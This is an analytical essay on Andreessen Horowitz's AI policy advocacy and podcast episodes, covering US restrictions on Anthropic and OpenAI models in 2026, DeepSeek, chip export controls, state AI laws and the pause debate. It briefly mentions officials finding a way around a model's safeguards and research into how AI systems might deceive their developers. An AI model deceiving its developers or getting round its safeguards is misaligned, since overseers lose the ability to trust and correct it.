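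Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department had used export controls, the powers that limit chip sales to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind.

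The shutdown lasted a little over two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cybersecurity organizations (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

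OpenAI had a milder experience. Masnick writes that the government made it limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. Altman said in July that the company had made changes during its talks with officials before going ahead, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In August the administration finished a voluntary procedure for companies to submit models before release. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* had earlier described the procedure, citing people familiar with it. By September OpenAI's Astra model was going through a voluntary review, which Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described government review before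 release as a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

Masnick wrote on 29 June that there had been "crickets" from the founders. They had plenty of opportunities to speak. On the same day, the a16z Show released an interview with Andreessen by the think tank CSIS, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* introduced him as a member of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Neither founder seems to have replied to Masnick since.

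Masnick is right that switching off a commercial model went much further than asking its developer for reports. It also targeted a model because of what someone might do with it, which the founders had condemned in 2024. His conclusion that policy never mattered to them is weaker. Trump repealed the order and eased the pressure on crypto, as they had hoped, and the restrictions fell on two large AI companies, not on startups or open-weight models. A supporter could reasonably still think the bargain was good, but could also object publicly to the restrictions, and the founders had promised to oppose any politician who threatened their industry, regardless of party.

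### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model called R1. DeepSeek had made it by training V3, a model it published in December 2024, to reason at length before answering, mostly by rewarding correct results. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek published its weights under a license that let anyone use and alter them. The release shocked the AI industry, and on 27 January Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of its stock market value.

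Investors were reacting mainly to the cost. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on the price of renting 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips. It was still very low, and it raised the question of whether the United States could keep its lead by limiting how many chips China could buy.

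Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X, comparing it to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On 6 February the a16z Podcast released "DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?", in which Casado talked with Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft who advises a16z. Sinofsky had published his argument in late January in an essay, "DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why". He thinks the large American companies improved AI by spending more because they had the money, and that someone with less would sooner or later find a cheaper way, as makers of personal computers did when mainframes were dominant. He expects AI to become cheap and run on ordinary devices.

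His history is a better guide to prices than to who leads. Personal computers replaced mainframes for most purposes because most people didn't need a mainframe, but a laboratory that learns DeepSeek's methods can apply them with ten times as many chips. Buchanan made this point to Klein, saying he expected AI to get cheaper for everybody while the best models still needed enormous computing power. He wanted America to win both competitions. He thought the press had exaggerated R1 and should have focused on V3 instead.

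Opponents of SB 1047 such as Casado also took DeepSeek as evidence that rules discouraging American companies from publishing their models wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own, and that startups everywhere would then build on Chinese models. This is a strong argument against an American restriction meant to keep China behind, but a weaker one against a restriction meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, which would at least reduce the number of capable models in circulation. Openness had also helped DeepSeek, whose first language model, in 2023, closely followed the design of Meta's Llama.

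### Chips for China

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Buchanan was one of a small group in the White House who pushed for the restrictions before ChatGPT existed, because they believed that computing power would decide who led in AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said his only regret was that the controls hadn't been stricter sooner. He would have used the 2023 technical limit from the beginning, and restricted high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment earlier.

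DeepSeek's own account of V3 supports Buchanan on the first point. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit within the 2022 limits, and China could buy it legally until the US government tightened them a year later. So V3 shows that the first controls had a large gap, and is poor evidence that controls can't work. Buchanan also said that DeepSeek seemed to have smuggled some of its chips, a problem that stricter limits alone won't solve. To address it, he said the government should pay for proper enforcement.

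The a16z Podcast gave time to both sides. On 21 March 2025 it released a conversation on "Winning the Global AI Race" between Midha, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Huang had been telling governments for more than a year that every country should produce its own AI, trained on its own language and culture, and open-weight models like Mistral's make that easier. The idea appeals to countries that don't want to depend on a few American suppliers. It would also bring many sales to Nvidia and to Mistral, in which a16z owned a stake.

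It conflicted with American policy at the time. In his last week in office, Biden had issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries. Trump withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. That month Huang called the controls on China a failure, because Nvidia had lost about half of its share of the Chinese market and Chinese companies were developing their own chips. Buchanan had answered this kind of argument in March, when he told Klein that buyers would take every advanced AI chip anyone could make. He conceded that Nvidia could charge more with a larger market, but thought national security mattered more.

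Amodei also wanted strict controls. Klein observed that AI companies generally favored them and chip companies didn't, which fits their interests, since controls hold back AI companies' Chinese rivals and take away chip companies' customers.

The dispute then narrowed to one chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. Trump's government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. On 15 August a16z's main podcast ran "H20s to China + 15%", a discussion led by Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk with two supporters of export controls, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND.

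The H20 is hard to judge because its value depends on the task. It does arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, and memory often limits how quickly a model can generate an answer one word at a time. Models like R1 generate thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so the H20 became more valuable as such models spread.

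Lutnick defended the sales by arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. That is possible, but the Chinese government was trying hard to prevent it, and in August and September told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips. The payment made the policy harder to defend, because taking 15% of the revenue didn't reduce any danger the chip posed to national security, and the government had no good reason to take the money if the chip was safe.

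Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the competition with China on the podcast on 22 September. Earlier that month, his firm had reported that the output of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, depended most on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had mostly bought abroad. This finding counts against Huang's claim that controls only strengthen Chinese competitors, at least for the next few years, and supports Buchanan's wish to have restricted the memory sooner.

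Policy has since moved towards Huang's position. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review and limited the quantities. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Chinese officials then held up many purchases because they wanted companies to buy from domestic suppliers.

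## State AI laws, the pause debate and the shows' influence, August 2025 to late 2026

The firm was also getting much of the policy it wanted on AI models. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models and promised to remove rules that slow AI down. Three weeks later, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed in *The State of American AI Policy* how Washington had gone from talk of pausing AI to talk of winning a race.

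getAbstract's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025) summarizes their explanation. They thought the debate under Biden was one-sided because startups, investors and academics mostly stayed out of it, which let others compare open models to nuclear weapons without evidence. Then the missing groups joined in, and China's progress made restrictions look self-defeating. Casado and Midha liked the plan's support for testing AI models, but wanted it to do more for universities.

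A simpler explanation is that Trump won the election, and he had promised to revoke Biden's order long before DeepSeek released R1. China's progress probably did more to build support for open models, which Biden's officials had also declined to restrict.

One speaker said America had spent 40 years learning how to balance the risks and benefits of new technology. In the video version, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), he says that to depart from that approach "we better have a pretty damn good reason". That approach is a sensible default for software that people can fix after it fails. But people who worry about catastrophe think AI, unlike earlier software, can't be relied on to be fixable after it fails, so the record of earlier software can't settle the matter.

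### Regulating uses

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, set out a policy programme on 6 September in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. They argue that a five-person startup can't follow rules written for companies with a thousand compliance staff. Perault wants the government to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Prosecutors and agencies would get more staff and better technical training, and would enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law against anyone who used AI to break it. Developers wouldn't need licenses, audits or impact assessments.

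An obvious alternative is to exempt small companies, as California did in SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it three weeks after the episode. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Perault said people often assure him that a rule will cover only three or five companies, but this doesn't reassure him because the firm wants startups to compete at the frontier too. But a startup with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers, and the small startups that were the reason for the programme are exempt from these duties.

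Perault said people often ask him whether the firm wants to deal with harms only after they occur. This is a serious objection to relying on punishment, because some harms may be irreversible and would have to be prevented. He answered that American law normally acts after a crime, and asked Torenberg to imagine the government predicting that he would break the law and moving against him first.

The comparison is poor, because testing a model before release is much more like the testing the law already requires for drugs and aircraft than like arresting someone for a future crime. Perault's better reply is that rules on development would probably fail to prevent the harm and would certainly burden startups. But that has to be argued rule by rule, and it is less convincing for rules that exempt startups.

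He also conceded that existing law is "probably not where we end". In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, a commentary for Fortune, Casado (2024) had urged lawmakers to rely on evidence rather than "existential angst". Perault takes from that commentary the test of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. Under that test, new policy should address the added danger once it appears.

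It is a good test, but applying it requires measurement, and developers have most of the evidence. Yet Perault listed disclosure thresholds and complicated transparency rules among the bad ideas of recent years. Government testing of the kind Casado and Midha praised could provide some of the missing evidence, if developers cooperate.

The evidence can also change quickly. Torenberg said on the episode that "we seem very far away" from AI that greatly helps terrorists or cybercriminals. By August 2026, a16z was running episodes titled "The Reality of AI-Powered Cyberattacks" and "How Do You Defend Against AI That Can Hack?" Some new policy now seems justified by the firm's own test, at least for cyberattacks.

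It isn't clear which rules on uses of AI the firm would accept. McCune said he couldn't think of a single case in which it argued for no regulation. Perault's example of a good bill was a Colorado proposal that would simply have confirmed that discriminating with AI is illegal, which he called going straight at the harm. He preferred it to the state's 2024 law, which requires companies to assess whether AI used in important decisions, such as hiring, might discriminate. But discrimination was already illegal, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a model was biased unless somebody has kept records.

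A month later Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for children. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #138 Part 2*, writes that a16z's lobbyists and their allies had pushed hard against it. The bill regulated offering a product to children, not building models. Newsom thought it was so broad that it might keep minors from using such tools at all, so a supporter of use-level rules could have opposed it in good faith. Still, the lobbying makes the firm's complaint that it is misunderstood less persuasive.

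### One national rule

McCune expected preemption, the second half of the programme, to take up most of the firm's effort. Perault wants Congress to govern AI development and the national market, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced by states in a single year, many aimed at how developers build models. Having to follow 50 different sets of rules would seriously hurt a startup, but most bills never become law.

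The main objection is that Congress has passed very little AI law, so overriding state laws could leave no rules in their place. McCune replied that the firm wants a federal framework, not an absence of rules. But the proposal before Congress that summer included no such framework. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and in July the Senate removed this moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

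McCune said critics had misread the moratorium as a ban on all state law. It did have exceptions, including for criminal penalties and for laws that treat AI like any other technology. But it would have blocked most other state laws written for AI, including laws on how AI is used, which Perault wanted to leave to the states. McCune said the firm might not completely agree with a ten-year ban.

He blamed the defeat on the "doomer crowd", on a partisan budget bill in which one or two Republican senators could sink the measure, and on poor organization by its supporters. The narrow margin did give individual senators a lot of power, but after a compromise collapsed, almost nobody in either party would vote for the moratorium.

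Perault also thought some state laws might be unconstitutional. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on other states' commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. He hoped states would use this test as a guide when writing laws. But the doctrine is a weak constraint. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who had to change were in other states.

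McCune said he had been in the founders' meeting with the Biden White House and that everything Andreessen and Horowitz had said about it was accurate. That makes him a third witness, though he works for them. His own description was milder than theirs. He said officials believed that only two or three companies would be able to compete, and wanted to restrict those companies tightly. He didn't mention an instruction to stop funding startups.

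### David Sacks and the executive order

The founders interviewed David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, in an episode dated 3 November in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he called overregulation by the states the biggest obstacle to winning the AI race. He expected nearly everyone to accept a single federal standard eventually, and thought the main dispute would be over how strict it should be.

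Sacks counted about 1,200 state bills and said a quarter of them came from California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Those four states have nearly a quarter of the country's people, so the share is about what one would expect. Colorado's law covers important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, rather than a chatbot's remarks. Sacks nonetheless said a model might break it by saying something bad about illegal immigrants, because the law protects people with limited English. He made a stronger point when he asked how a developer could foresee every decision in which a customer might use its model.

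Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had compared AI to shapes that frighten a child in the dark. Sacks took this as an admission that the fear was made up, although in his own retelling the lights go on and the monsters are there.

Sacks's better evidence was secondhand. A lawyer reported that Clark, answering questions, had called transparency laws like SB 53 a step towards government approval of new models. Wanting new models to need approval doesn't show that a company's fears are insincere. One of the founders asked why Anthropic was buying chips so fast if it believed in the monster. The company usually answers that others would build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully, which is convenient for Anthropic but doesn't contradict its stated fears.

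Sacks said that making developers get permission from Washington would be a disaster, because approvals take months or years and new models come out every few months. The a16z Show reran the interview on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. Sacks had also described Silicon Valley as "pulling back" from the idea that human-level AI was close, but in September 2026 the show had Greg Brockman on to explain why OpenAI "Says We're Entering the AGI Era".

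Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's misuse. Perault had proposed something very similar.

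An executive order can't cancel a state law, so companies still have to obey the law unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order. The state legislature had passed it in June 2025, though Perault said in September that none of the state bills the firm had worried about that year had passed.

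### Open models and the case against a pause

In July 2026 the a16z Show turned to open models and regulation for about a week. a16z lists episodes with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face on 20 July, former a16z partner Sriram Krishnan on 24 July ("Open Source AI's Biggest Week Yet"), Horowitz on 26 July ("The Fight Over Open Source AI") and Steven Sinofsky on 27 July.

In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it. He criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until it has been shown to be safe. He thinks existing laws may already cover many of the risks, and that open source has historically sped up innovation. His argument is strong against detailed technical rules, which can go out of date within months. It is weaker against a duty to report tests or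 accidents, because those reports would help governments understand the technology. Waiting is also risky if companies come to depend on a system before anyone finds out what is wrong with it.

Politicians and an AI company both called for a slowdown that year. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers. Improve the News' *Anthropic Urges AI Labs to Pause Frontier Development* covers Anthropic's appeal to other laboratories and the arguments on both sides. Supporters want restraint that outsiders can verify, while opponents argue that a pause would make everyone less safe because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems.

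The a16z Show took the opponents' side in September, with episodes featuring Sinofsky ("AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate", September 21) and Eddy Lazzarin ("The Case Against an AI Pause", September 24). Leicht, who is not an investor, makes the most interesting version of that case in *Press Play To Continue*. He argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks a pause's popularity won't last, that the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back, and that the campaign is already making AI politics worse.

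*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht mostly asserts these things. It also points out that he admits a government could enact a pause, which many opponents of a pause deny. The disagreement is about what a real pause would look like. A moratorium on American data centers might move construction abroad. An agreement among the leading laboratories would avoid that problem but be harder to reach, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

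Andreessen's essay of 26 October, *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos* (2026), is about office software, although it sounds like part of this debate. It promotes a product for managing AI agents from Replit, a startup that a16z has backed. Andreessen says important technologies enter workplaces chaotically, and that companies should rein in the chaos just enough to keep the enthusiasm alive. He quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complaining that with most agents "nobody can see what they did". People who want safety rules make the same complaint, but Andreessen's remedy is a product that companies can choose to buy.

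### Guests who disagreed

The a16z Show also interviewed people who don't share the firm's views. On 9 April 2026 Lazzarin hosted a debate on "Who Controls AI Acceleration?" between Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular. In 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, governments might cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, which goes much further than anything in SB 1047.

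Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI systems might deceive their developers, appeared in August, and Nick Bostrom in October. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that Andreessen calls a category error. But Bostrom has also written about the people who will die of disease if advanced AI arrives late, so he isn't simply an opponent of the firm.

The choice of company guests is more lopsided. From late January to early November 2026, the firm's episode list includes at least five with people from OpenAI and apparently none with anyone from Anthropic. In March, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, the show interviewed Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the other side.

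Most episodes are not about AI policy, and a regular listener would hear far more about running a company than about regulation. Judging by their titles, about five of the 30 episodes in September 2026 concerned AI policy: the two against safety language and a pause, two on open AI, and one partly on "AI pacing". Others were about cancer vaccines, payments and hip-hop pioneers.

### How much the shows mattered

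McCune said that after the moratorium failed, its supporters needed to explain the proposals through writing and podcasts, agree on a common position, and build up their political advocacy, which he called "probably the most important" of the three. The firm had donated to a super PAC, Leading the Future, to support that advocacy. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.

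The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from a16z and Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Unlike a podcast, a super PAC can make legislators fear losing their seats. McCune argued that the industry was only catching up with effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund work on AI risk and, he said, had spent far more over ten years. He gave no figures, and much of that money went to research, not elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

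Two of the firm's partners also joined the government, Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the federal personnel office. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, credits the firm with successfully pushing for Trump's order against state laws. His article is advocacy, written for the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct. It covers 18 of the investments he considers the firm's most notorious, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

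One of his examples, a16z's investment in Doublespeed, does bear on the Little Tech programme. Perault said the firm has no financial interest in scammy products, because its funds run for ten years and depend on people trusting AI. In October 2025 a16z put $1 million into Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts for advertisers and calls itself a "bot farm" in its own video. The investment was tiny for a16z, but it shows that a firm with a long time horizon can still fund such products.

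The direct audience for policy episodes may be small. The YouTube version of Casado and Midha's August 2025 conversation had about 4,400 views when the summary service Glasp recorded it. That count excludes people who listened to the audio or watched short clips on X, and even a few thousand views could matter if some of the viewers were congressional staff. But an audience of this size seems very unlikely to have changed public opinion.

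The Sacks interview has the clearest example of a story passing from the founders to an official. Sacks reminded Andreessen of his account of meeting Biden's staff, and cited it as evidence that they had planned to ban open source and pick two or three winners. One of the founders then confirmed it. Andreessen had also told the story on other people's programmes, so its spread can't be credited entirely to the firm's own shows. Sacks was also an investor who already agreed with the founders about regulation. He used the podcast to explain his policy to sympathetic hosts, but there is no sign that the policy came from the podcast.

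The firm has also lost some important fights. Wiener got a narrower law passed in California, New York followed, and the Trump administration restricted two companies' models in June 2026. The public wasn't on the firm's side either when this campaign began. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.
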